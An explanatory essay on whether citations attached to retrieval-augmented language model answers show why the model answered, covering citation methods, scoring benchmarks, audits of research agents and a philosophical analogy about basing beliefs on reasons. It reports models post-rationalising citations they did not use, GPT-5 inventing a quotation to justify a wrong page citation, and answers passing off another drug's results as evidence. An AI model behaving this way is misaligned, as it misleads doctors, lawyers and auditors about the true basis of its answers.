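# Are retrieved citations an adequate explanation of why a language model answered?

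## What a cited answer is and how it is made

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. Many products built on language models now attach citations to their answers. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who types "What is the capital of Germany?" and gets the answer "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]", where [1] opens a web page or a passage from a document. The example is useful because nothing about it looks wrong. Berlin is the capital, and the cited document contains that very sentence.

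A reader can still take the citation mark in two ways. It may mean that source 1 supports the statement, which anyone can check by reading both. Or it may mean that the model got the statement from source 1, so that a different page might have led to a different answer. Reading the page does not settle this second claim, because it is about how the model arrived at its output.

The companies that sell these products use both senses. *Citations*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the feature in Claude, promises passages that "support each claim", while Anthropic's announcement of the feature describes citations for claims "derived from the source material". OpenAI's documentation for web search describes citation data that mark "where those sources were used" in an answer. The companies probably didn't mean much by the difference. The two senses are easy to confuse in a case like Berlin.

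### From question to answer

Developers usually build such a product with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents, software places them in the model's input, and the model then produces its answer. Lewis, Perez et al. (2020) introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by joining a trained text model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Models of the time held many facts but had limited ability to access and manipulate them precisely.

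Wallat and colleagues used a fairly ordinary pipeline. Before receiving any questions, the system splits Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and puts the page's title at the start of each chunk. It then uses the user's question as a query and retrieves 30 chunks with BM25, a scoring formula that favours passages sharing words with the query and gives rare words more weight. Many other systems instead use an embedding model, which turns the query and the passages into lists of numbers, and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A second model reranks the 30 chunks, and the top five go to the answering model along with the question. The answering model was Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and which Cohere trained specifically to give answers grounded in documents. Everything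 in the model's input at this point is its context, which consists of the instructions, the question and the five passages.

Then the model generates the answer. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of these systems, writes a plain language model as P(y | x), the probability of an answer y given a question x. Retrieval changes this to P(y | x, d), where d is the retrieved text. The model generates y one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the question, the passages and the tokens already written. If the context contains five passages, d covers all five, and the formula has no separate term for how much passage 1 contributed to the word "Berlin", which could be a lot or nothing. Researchers can measure that contribution with some effort, but generating the answer does not measure it.

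*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, points out that standard retrieval-augmented generation has no built-in way to produce citations. Developers therefore have to add one. A common method is to number the passages and instruct the model, with a few worked examples, to write the right numbers after its statements. The model then produces the mark [1] in the same way as it produces a word such as "Berlin". Command R+ uses more steps. It predicts which passages are relevant, predicts which of them to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them.

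### Two places the word "Berlin" can come from

A language model can complete "The capital of Germany is" without being given a passage, because training on large amounts of text leaves many facts recoverable from its parameters alone. Researchers call this store parametric memory. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early test of it that turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in [Mask]", and measured how highly the model ranked the right word. The model had no document to consult, so a right answer had to come from its parameters.

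Once a retrieved passage is in the prompt, the model can draw a word either from the passage or from what it learned in training. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) calls the choice between these two sources arbitration. When both sources give "Berlin", the output is the same whichever one the model relied on.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 120 questions it already answered without any document. When given a passage that agreed with its answer, the model repeated that answer 119 times. The researchers then edited the passages to name a different answer, such as Rome instead of Paris. The model followed the edited passage 75 times, kept its old answer 37 times, and did neither 8 times. The 119 agreeing answers gave no hint of this split. Yu and colleagues add that the edited passages show whether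 the model follows changed evidence, which is not quite the same as showing where the original answer came from.

Models often follow a supplied passage even when it conflicts with their memory. On a second set of questions, the same Llama model followed the conflicting passage 94% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of the five models it tested followed a single supplied passage in at least 94% of cases, whether their certainty about the fact was low or high. It also cites a 2024 result in which six models dropped the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases when a passage, even an irrelevant one, preceded the question. Whether a model follows its memory or the passage therefore depends on the model, the question and the passage, and a reader who sees only the finished answer cannot tell which it followed.

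### Three ways of attaching the citation

Whether a citation mark could convey this information depends on how the system makes the mark. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes three methods by the order in which their steps happen.

In post-hoc citation, the answer is written first, and a second search then looks for a passage that agrees with each statement and attaches a link to it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial tool that does this for any text, using up to 200 reference passages. Given two passages about the film *Titanic*, the tool finds a citation for the sentence naming James Cameron as director and another for the release date of 1997. It gives no citation for "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", because only half of that sentence is true. The tool is useful, but it accepts text written by a person as readily as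 text from a model, and it receives no information about what the writer had read, so its links cannot provide any. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful "by design", even when the model saw retrieved documents before answering, as long as a separate search supplies the citations. Such a link may lead to the document the model relied on, but only by chance.

In generative citation, the model writes the citation marks along with the answer. In Anthropic's version, software splits the documents into sentences, the model writes pointers to those sentences as it answers, and software turns the pointers into quoted text. The documentation gives an example with a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and a question about the colour of each. The sample response cites the right sentence for each colour, though a model would also have got both colours right without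 the document.

Marks of this kind could reflect which passages the model used, since the passages, the answer and the marks all pass through one computation. Wallat and colleagues accept this but add that there is no guarantee. Part of the difficulty is that the model writes "Berlin" before it writes [1]. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of mark as a local one, based on the text so far and the retrieved evidence. The model might produce the same [1] by searching the passages for a match to "Berlin" or by keeping track of where "Berlin" came from.

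The third method, attribution-first, selects the evidence first and then writes the text from it, so the citation is settled before the writing starts. Slobodkin and colleagues built such a system in *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024). Its citations point to much shorter stretches of text, and they cut the time people needed for fact-checking by almost half. Of the three methods, this one's structure gives the best reason to think that the citations reflect what the model used, because the system knows which evidence it supplied for each piece of text. This doesn't prove that the model used the evidence, because it also has parametric memory and would write "Berlin" with or without the selected sentence. The method also takes more time because it needs extra model calls.

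Post-hoc citation, the method least likely to reflect which sources the model used, has done well on other measures. Saxena and colleagues compared it with generative citation, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two expert annotators found every claim properly backed in 78% of post-hoc answers and 69% of generative ones. On that basis, they recommend post-hoc citation as the default for high-stakes uses such as healthcare and law. The recommendation is reasonable for readers who want to verify a statement, but not for those who want to learn why the system made it.

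Researchers disagree about what a model should do in the Berlin case. Buchmann and Gurevych want it to cite the relevant document even when the fact is already in its parametric memory, because the reader needs something to check. Wallat and colleagues hold that a model which answered from memory should cite itself or omit the citation. Both positions are reasonable given what each group takes [1] to mean, but a single mark cannot meet both requirements.

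Users also can't always find out which method a product uses. For its Gemini models, Google returns the answer with a separate table that links parts of the answer to web sources, and the developer's code inserts the citation marks. The documentation explains how to read the table but not how Google computes the links.

### Search assistants and research agents

The pipeline described so far searches once, using the user's own words. In the search assistants of 2026, the model decides whether to search and writes its own queries. In OpenAI's version, it can also open a page and look for a phrase in it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a model that rewords its query based on the first results and searches again before answering. Research agents search this way to write long cited reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents,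 and the leading commercial ones made between 73 and 211 tool calls (single actions such as a search).

This makes the second sense of [1] harder to define. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites. A page the model opened early may have suggested the query that led to the cited page, and so shaped the answer without being cited. In a long report, it is also less clear which sentences a citation covers. Onweller and colleagues had to build a rule into their software that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it, since models commonly cite that way.

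Most controlled experiments use the simpler pipeline, because researchers can edit a few fixed passages and run the model again. In *Cited but Unused*, for example, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) mainly gave five passages per question to open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It is uncertain how far such results apply to an agent that reads a hundred pages.

### Why the difference matters

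*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* describes answers from this kind of system as "both grounded and explainable". Khan and Bhuyan (2026), however, start *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* from the observation that a system can give the right answer and cite a source it did not use. These two views raise the question of whether retrieved citations adequately explain why a language model answered as it did.

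Whether a model drew its answer from the cited passage or added the citation afterwards hardly matters when the question is the capital of Germany. It matters more in law and medicine, where, as Wallat and colleagues argue, the documents are complex enough that a quick check of the source may miss a mistake. If a doctor asks about a dose and finds it in the hospital guideline that the answer cites, she has a good reason to believe it, however the citation was made. Abbas and colleagues would go further and say that a passage which agrees with a claim but didn't produce it cannot confirm it. That seems too strong for a reliable guideline. The worry is more serious when the retrieved passages conflict, because if a system answers from memory and then cites the only one of five passages that matches, the doctor doesn't see the other four.

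A lawyer also has a use for the second sense. If a memo rests on one judgment and a higher court overturns it, he needs to know whether the system would have reached the same conclusion without that judgment. An auditor may have only the second sense to go on. After something has gone wrong, she has to use a log of answers and citations to say what the organisation should fix. Correcting the cited document will help if it produced the bad answer, but if the model answered from memory and the citation came afterwards, the model may still give the same answer.

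## Whether the cited source supports the claim

A doctor who checks a dose against the cited guideline relies on the first sense of the citation mark, that the source supports the statement. This sense is the easier one to measure, but an auditor still needs to define "supports" and find a way to score answers that contain many sentences and citations.

### The "according to" test

Most later studies take their definition from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Under this definition, a statement s is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) if the system supplies with it some parts P of a body of documents, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, and a "generic hearer" agrees, at a chosen level of confidence, with the sentence "According to P, s".

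In one example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system answers that he was 25. The source paragraph doesn't state his age, but it gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and dates the album *Wonderwall Music* to November 1968. The answer counts as supported because a reader can work out his age from those dates. Support therefore allows some inference, and how much depends on what the reader knows. If a source gives the running times of three films, and these total 558 minutes, it supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only for a reader who knows that those films make up the trilogy.

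The test applies to what a sentence means in its conversation. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested on its own because it doesn't specify who "he" is or when he was 25. Rashkin and colleagues therefore first expand it into what linguists call an explicature, a full statement that names Harrison and the album.

### Scoring a three-sentence answer

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark made up of questions, document collections and scoring rules. ALCE turns this idea into two scores. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

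Let φ(p, s) be 1 if text p supports sentence s and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be the set of passages that s cites. The sentence has a recall of 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, with all the passages in C joined into one text. A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1, which means that c doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without c. A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant.

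Suppose a system writes this answer:

- "George Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles", citing passage 1.
- "He was 25 when his first solo album came out", citing passages 1, 2 and 3.
- "The album sold a million copies", citing passage 2.

Passage 1 gives Harrison's role in the band and his date of birth, passage 2 gives the title and release date of his first solo album, and passage 3 describes a recording studio. The first two sentences have a recall of 1. The third has a recall of 0 because passage 2 contains no sales figures. Recall for the answer is 2/3.

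The answer has five citations, and the one on the first sentence counts. On the second sentence, passages 1 and 2 both count because removing either would leave the sentence unsupported. Passage 3 is irrelevant, so it doesn't count. The citation on the third sentence automatically fails because that sentence is unsupported. Precision is therefore 3/5, or 60%.

Under the precision rule, adding a citation that supports a sentence can lower the score. If the second sentence also cited a passage 4 that gave Harrison's age outright, passages 1 and 2 would count as irrelevant, because passage 4 makes each of them unnecessary. Precision would fall to 2/6, or 33%, although the reader would have more to check the sentence against. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks partial support. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same answers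 under ALCE's rule and a revised one, and gpt-3.5-turbo's precision rose from 39.5% to 72.3%. Precision figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### Entailment checkers

People can decide φ by reading, but this is slow and expensive. Gao and colleagues used an entailment checker, a model that predicts whether one text implies another (natural language inference, or NLI). Software joins the cited passages into a premise, enters the sentence as the hypothesis, and records the model's output as 1 or 0. The output of their 11-billion-parameter checker, TRUE, matched human judgments on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions. Many newer audits use a prompted general-purpose language model instead.

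Checkers are less reliable when the support is spread over several documents. Buchmann and Gurevych cite a finding that accuracy can drop to about 50% in complex cases, which is no better than guessing if the source supports the claim in half of them. Their example is a question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital and another dates a coup in Kinshasa to 28 March 2004, so a complete answer has to cite both.

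To avoid depending on a checker, Buchmann and Gurevych used questions for which they already knew the answer and the documents needed to reach it. They looked only at questions the model had answered correctly, so that a wrong answer would not count as a citation error. When a question required only one document, GPT-5.2 always cited it. When a question chained two to four facts, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the needed documents. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, cited 14% of the needed documents on the chained questions.

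A model checking legal citations can catch an unrelated case but miss a wrong page number. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 configurations of commercial models as checkers, using about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Verma corrupted some citations by substituting a different case and others by changing only the page number. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

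In one of these tests, the text quoted a ruling on the need to read statements in context, and Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, where the court discusses competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it with a quotation that isn't on the page. It invented a justification like this for about two-thirds of the errors it missed. Telling the models to check the specific page helped them catch more errors, but it also made them reject more good citations. On court opinions, GPT-5's detection rate rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and its false alarm rate from 11.6% to 16.9%.

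Some of these misses may not be real, since the legal analysts Verma consulted agreed with the study's labels only 84% to 88% of the time. Even so, the models seem to count a passage on the right topic as support for the exact statement. Audits that use a model as the judge may therefore overstate how often sources support the claims that cite them.

### From search engines to research agents

The first large audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), had 34 people judge answers to 1,450 queries, collected from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). The standard was strict, since every statement about the world needed a source, even "The Pope is Catholic". Citation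 precision was negatively correlated with the perceived usefulness of answers (−0.96). Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some engines copied from the pages they cited, which makes support easy but often gives the user text that doesn't answer the question.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. For the research agents of 2026, Onweller and colleagues checked separately whether the link opens, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the facts in the claim. They used 130 research queries. A language model judged the second and third checks, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its factual judgments to calibrate it. A claim failed the factual check if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain.

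Twelve of the 14 models had working links more than 94% of the time, and all the leading commercial models cited pages on the right topic more than 80% of the time. The models did much worse on the factual check, which tests whether the cited page supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 77%, while GPT-5.4 scored 48% even though effectively all its links worked. GPT-5 Mini scored 39%, and the open model OSS-120B scored lowest, at 24%. Part of the shortfall may come from the rule that a citation covers all the uncited sentences before it, since some citations may have been intended to cover fewer sentences, but this is unlikely to explain most of it.

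When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual score fell from 79% to 17%, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%. Scores for working links and relevant sources stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, but longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. In either case, a reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages will overestimate how well the sources support a long report.

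### Invented sources and unsupported claims

A single support score combines errors that call for different remedies. The best-known error is the invented source. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. Anyone with a legal database can catch this error, and retrieval makes that even easier because software can compare each reference with the documents supplied to the model. *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology* (2026) reports such a comparison for 136 biological hypotheses, with no invalid references found. It also cautions that this result doesn't show that the cited items support the hypotheses.

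The second problem, a real source that doesn't support the claim, takes more work to find. Verma reproduces an example from a court filing that cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct volume and page references. The filing attributes to the case a quotation about lawyers' duty to monitor compliance. The quotation resembles principles discussed in the *Zubulake* rulings but isn't in the opinion. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes a study called SourceCheckup, which tested whether the sources cited in medical answers supported the statements in them. Working links did not guarantee full support, even when the models used retrieval.

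Many citations that fail to fully support an answer still support part of it. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) sorted 234 answers from Vicuna-13B, an early open model. The citations supported the answer in 44.4% of cases, supported only part of it in 24.8%, contradicted it in 10.7%, and were irrelevant in 12.0%. The remaining cases had other problems, such as unclear answers. Partly supported answers may cause readers the most trouble, because a reader can find half of the sentence in the source and stop looking.

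### The right document but the wrong passage

A citation to a 40-page file is less useful if it points to the wrong table. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs. Each model had to answer the question and mark the paragraph, table or figure that contained the evidence. A response earned credit only if the answer was right and either the marked region matched enough of the necessary evidence or a judge model rated it as supporting the answer.

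GPT-5.4 had the highest average grade for its answers, 87.1 out of 100, but only 59.0% of its responses earned credit when the evidence was graded too. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview did best on this combined measure, at 76.0%. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 85.9 for its answers and 17.5% on the combined measure. Because the first number is an average grade and the second is a share of responses, we can't use the gap between them to calculate exactly how many right answers had wrong citations. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, defines a more direct measure, the fraction of correct answers that fail to cite appropriate evidence.

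Imprecise box boundaries accounted for only 1% to 5% of failures. A wrong page or a wrong element accounted for 35% to 52%, and the rest were wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, a press report on the study, the Gemini 3 models found the right page in over 87% of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B, the strongest open model, in just under 58%. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *L-CiteEval*, had found a similar divide on long texts, where open models produced answers about as good as those of closed models but were much less faithful to the supplied text.

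Ma and colleagues removed the questions that one Qwen model could answer without any document. A right answer with a wrong box therefore often suggests that the model read the right passage but pointed somewhere else, although a stronger model such as GPT-5.4 may know some facts that the Qwen model didn't.

Auditors disagree about how serious it is when a citation gives the wrong location within a source. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false legal citations, counts an accurate quotation with the wrong page number as false. This is harsh if the reader can search for the quotation, but more reasonable for a paraphrased point in a long opinion, where the page number may be the only practical way to find the passage.

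### Evidence about the wrong drug

An answer can also cite a real source and report its findings accurately, even though those findings are about something else. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim studied this failure in medical systems in *Deceptive Grounding* (2026). A user asks about drug X, the search returns a study of drug Y, and the answer presents Y's results as evidence about X. Across 13 models, this happened in 8% to 87% of cases under the most adversarial conditions. Models with additional medical training were not safer, with rates as high as 86.7%.

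Caruzzo and colleagues measured the error in a deployed system, which better indicates everyday risk. They found it in 7.8% of 740 drug–disease pairs, and in 13.6% for recently approved drugs. When they removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the models made up results instead of taking them from another drug.

Caruzzo and colleagues say that existing citation checks miss the error because every claim has a real source document. The "according to" test should catch it, at least if the judge applies the test as Rashkin and colleagues wrote it. In an answer about drug X, "It halved the relapse rate" refers to X, but the source reports that result for drug Y. A checker that compares only that sentence with the passage cannot detect the mismatch. A fairly simple remedy may be to add a check on whether the evidence concerns the drug in question. One such check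 found 98.7% of these errors, and 97.0% of the cases it flagged were real errors.

### What a perfect score would establish

If an answer had perfect recall and precision, and the checker made no mistakes, a reader who opened the sources would find support for every statement. The doctor could confirm a dose in a minute, and the lawyers in *Mata* would have avoided sanctions.

Support from the cited source would not make an answer true or sufficient. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality to other measures, so a false statement can pass their test if a bad web page contains it. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) measured credibility separately from support, using 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones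 more often on sensitive topics. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that retrieval-based medical answers can be dangerous even when they are literally accurate to their sources.

Several citations can also look like more evidence than they are, because two papers that support the sentence may report the same clinical trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) instructs its checker not to count such papers as independent studies. ALCE's precision rule has no such condition, so both citations would get full marks.

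A perfect score also wouldn't establish where the claim came from. The entailment checker φ takes only a sentence and some passages as input, with no information about how the model produced the sentence, so it doesn't detect sources that the model cited but didn't use. The scores don't cover pages that a search engine read but didn't cite, either.

In the ALCE experiments, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer factual questions without any documents, then used a search to attach citations. These answers were nearly as accurate as the ones ChatGPT wrote from retrieved passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but their citation recall was much lower (26.7% against 73.6%). The low recall means that the passages found afterwards often didn't support the sentences they were attached to. It doesn't show that ChatGPT answered from memory, because a better search could have raised the score without changing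 the answers.

Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT write four answers to each question from passages, in the same way as before, and kept the one with the highest citation recall. This raised citation recall from 73.6% to 84.8%.

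## What it means for an answer to rest on a source

ALCE's scores for an answer would be the same whichever model had written it. To say that an answer rests on its source, we need a definition that takes the model into account. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, give one for a property they call citation faithfulness. Suppose a model has a set of retrieved documents A in its context and writes a statement that expresses a claim c. Its citation of a document a is faithful if:

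- a is one of the documents in A,
- a supports c, and
- a causally influenced c.

The definition refers to the full claim because the cited words are often too short to test. In one example, a model attaches a citation to the word "tallest", and the full claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. The 2024 preprint by Wallat and colleagues applied the conditions to the statement itself. The change to the full claim is an improvement, since a page about Berlin's nightlife could make a model more likely to write "Berlin" without having any bearing on which city is the capital.

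The first condition excludes some real causes of an answer. A model may have learned during training that Berlin is the capital of Germany from a Wikipedia page that a separate search later attaches to its answer. The page would then have helped to cause the answer, but the citation would still be unfaithful because the page wasn't in the context.

The third condition is the hardest to apply. Wallat and colleagues explain it as information flowing from the document to the claim, and they admit that the definition is "somewhat abstract". Researchers have no single agreed test of whether an explanation is faithful, for citations or for anything else. Wallat and colleagues therefore add two requirements that any faithful citation should meet:

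1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either give a different statement or reach the same one in another way, such as from another document or from memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

The first requirement is difficult to test because of its "or". Suppose a researcher changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the passage and the model still answers "Berlin". The model may have ignored the passage both times, or it may have relied on the passage the first time and rejected the altered version in favour of its memory, which the requirement allows. Wallat and colleagues did not test this requirement because they thought current techniques could not reveal enough about the model's internal process.

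They tested the second requirement by copying words from an answer into other documents, and the model cited the altered document in up to 57% of cases. This requirement concerns how the model places its citations, and only indirectly what influenced the answer. A model could answer every question from memory and still pass, if it chose supporting passages so carefully that the planted words never misled it. None of its citations would be faithful. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a citation is faithful, although failing it is evidence against the citation.

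### Support and use

A cited passage may or may not support the answer, and the model may or may not have used it, which gives four combinations. In each example below, adapted from Wallat and colleagues, the model answers "Berlin" and cites the passage.

| | The model used the passage | The model did not use the passage |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports the answer | The passage reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the model takes the answer from it. The citation is faithful. | The passage reads the same, but the model answers from memory and then finds a passage that agrees. The citation is post-rationalised. |
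| The passage does not support the answer | The passage reads "Bonn is no longer the capital". It steers the model away from Bonn, and the model cites it for Berlin. | The passage reads "Berlin has the best night-life". The model answers from memory and cites the passage because it contains the word "Berlin". |

A reader can tell the top row from the bottom row by opening the source. The finished answer gives no way to tell the left column from the right, and in the top row even the cited text is the same in both columns.

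Wallat and colleagues use "post-rationalisation" for a process in which the model produces an answer from parametric memory and then searches the documents for something that agrees, perhaps only by matching words. The prefix "post" is slightly misleading, since even a faithful citation usually comes after the words it supports. A citation is post-rationalised because the answer did not depend on the cited source. The answer needn't have come from memory. If a model takes "Berlin" from passage 3 but cites passage 1, the citation misleads the reader about passage 1 in much the same way.

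### Other names for similar distinctions

Researchers used the word "attribution" for both support and influence before anyone defined citation faithfulness. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative attribution identifies a source that confirms an output, and a contributive attribution identifies a source that helped cause it.

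Let z be a piece of an answer together with its question, and let a be a source. The corroborative score v_corr(z, a) is 1 if a confirms z and 0 if it doesn't. The contributive score v_cont^M(z, a) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how important a was to the model M. Only the contributive score depends on the model, so if a different model wrote the same sentence, the corroborating sources would stay the same, but the contributing sources might all change.

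Worledge and colleagues define a training source's contribution by comparing the model with one trained without that source. An appendix extends the definition to retrieved passages by comparing the model's answer with what it would have output if the passage had been missing from its context. They score the difference in two ways. One measures how much worse the model predicts the original answer without the source, and the other checks whether the new answer still supports the original. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If a model trained without some source answers "3,475,000 meters", that source did not contribute on the second measure, because the two answers mean the same. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source did contribute, because the new answer no longer supports the exact figure.

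In these terms, a faithful citation is both corroborative and contributive, and its source comes from the context.

Research on explaining models in general offers an older distinction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will rely on it.

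Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers also cannot infer faithfulness from how much an explanation helps users. For example, a system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers. Citations could help readers in the same way if a system found good sources mainly for its correct answers.

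Plausibility is also different from support. A hurried reader can be convinced by a page that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim, as with some of the research agents' links, or be left unconvinced by a dense legal opinion that does support it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against trusting a method because its design seems to guarantee faithfulness. By that standard, attribution-first systems need the same tests as any other.

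The word "faithfulness" can mislead because many papers on retrieval use "answer faithfulness" to mean support, or agreement between an answer and the retrieved text. A vendor could truthfully report a high faithfulness score for a system that answers everything from memory, provided the retrieved passages agree with its answers. Interpreting such a score requires knowing whether the researchers changed the model's input or only compared its output with the sources.

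### The lawyer and the tarot cards

Philosophers have a similar problem with people, who can have a good reason for a belief but hold it for some other reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. The account concerns human minds, but the distinction between having a good reason available and answering because of it applies to a model whether or not the model has beliefs.

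In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter describe cases in which Sam believes it will rain. In one, she has seen a reliable forecast giving a 95% chance of rain, but she doesn't trust forecasts and just woke up feeling sure, so her belief does not rest on the forecast. In another, she believes it because of her horoscope, so her belief has a basis, but a bad one. In a third, she trusts the forecast and bases her belief on it. If Sam in the first case gave the forecast as her reason, she would be doing what a model does when it post-rationalises a citation.

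On most accounts, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes the belief. The best-known objection is a case that Keith Lehrer published in 1971. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in tarot cards, and he comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that he recognizes as proof of the client's innocence. But like everyone else, he badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and the reasoning alone could not overcome that desire, so only the cards sustain his belief.

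Lehrer thought the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent. If so, and if knowledge requires a belief to rest on good reasons, then a belief can rest on reasons that don't cause it. A model would be in a similar position if it answered from memory, correctly recognised that passage 1 proves the answer, and cited it. On Lehrer's view, we might say that the answer rests on passage 1 even though the passage didn't cause it.

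Alvin Goldman replied in 1979 by denying the intuition. He found the example "unconvincing" because, when he clearly imagined a lawyer who believed solely because of the cards, it seemed wrong to say that the lawyer knew his client was innocent, or was even justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the worry is that the lawyer didn't take proper account of his good reason when he formed the belief.

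Bondy and Carter agree with Lehrer about basing, though they don't argue that the lawyer has knowledge. They hold that someone has made an inference if they believe some premises, believe a conclusion, and take the first belief to be a good reason for the second. On their view, making an inference is enough for basing. In their simpler version of the case, a lawyer reasons skilfully from good evidence, but brain scientists prevent the evidence from having any causal effect on her belief. They ask why that should matter if she has made a normal inference.

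The case of Ezekiel is a difficulty for views on which recognising a reason for a belief can sometimes be enough for the belief to rest on it. Ezekiel believes whatever his cult leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It would be odd to conclude that his belief about the price of bread now rests on his belief in God. A developer's instruction to cite a source for every sentence could have a similar effect on a model. The model would link each statement to a passage, but more because of the instruction than because of the passage. Keith Korcz, who holds a view of this kind, deals with Ezekiel by requiring the recognition to come from the reason and the belief themselves.

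This disagreement matters less for auditing than it seems to, because both sides accept that the cards sustain the lawyer's belief and that the evidence doesn't. They disagree about whether he is justified, and perhaps about whether every explanation of a belief must be causal. An auditor who wants to know what would have changed the lawyer's mind gets the same answer from Goldman as from Bondy and Carter. Someone who only wants to know whether the client is innocent can ignore the cards and check the proof.

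### Difficult cases for "causally influenced"

One way to test whether a passage influenced an answer is to delete the passage and see whether the answer changes, which is a form of ablation. Another is to alter the fact in the passage and see whether the answer changes to match, which is a substitution test. Both are reasonable, but they can give different results.

The Berlin example is already difficult because the passage and the model's memory are each enough to produce the answer. The model gives the same answer if the passage is deleted, but may well give a different one if the passage is altered, as often happened in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

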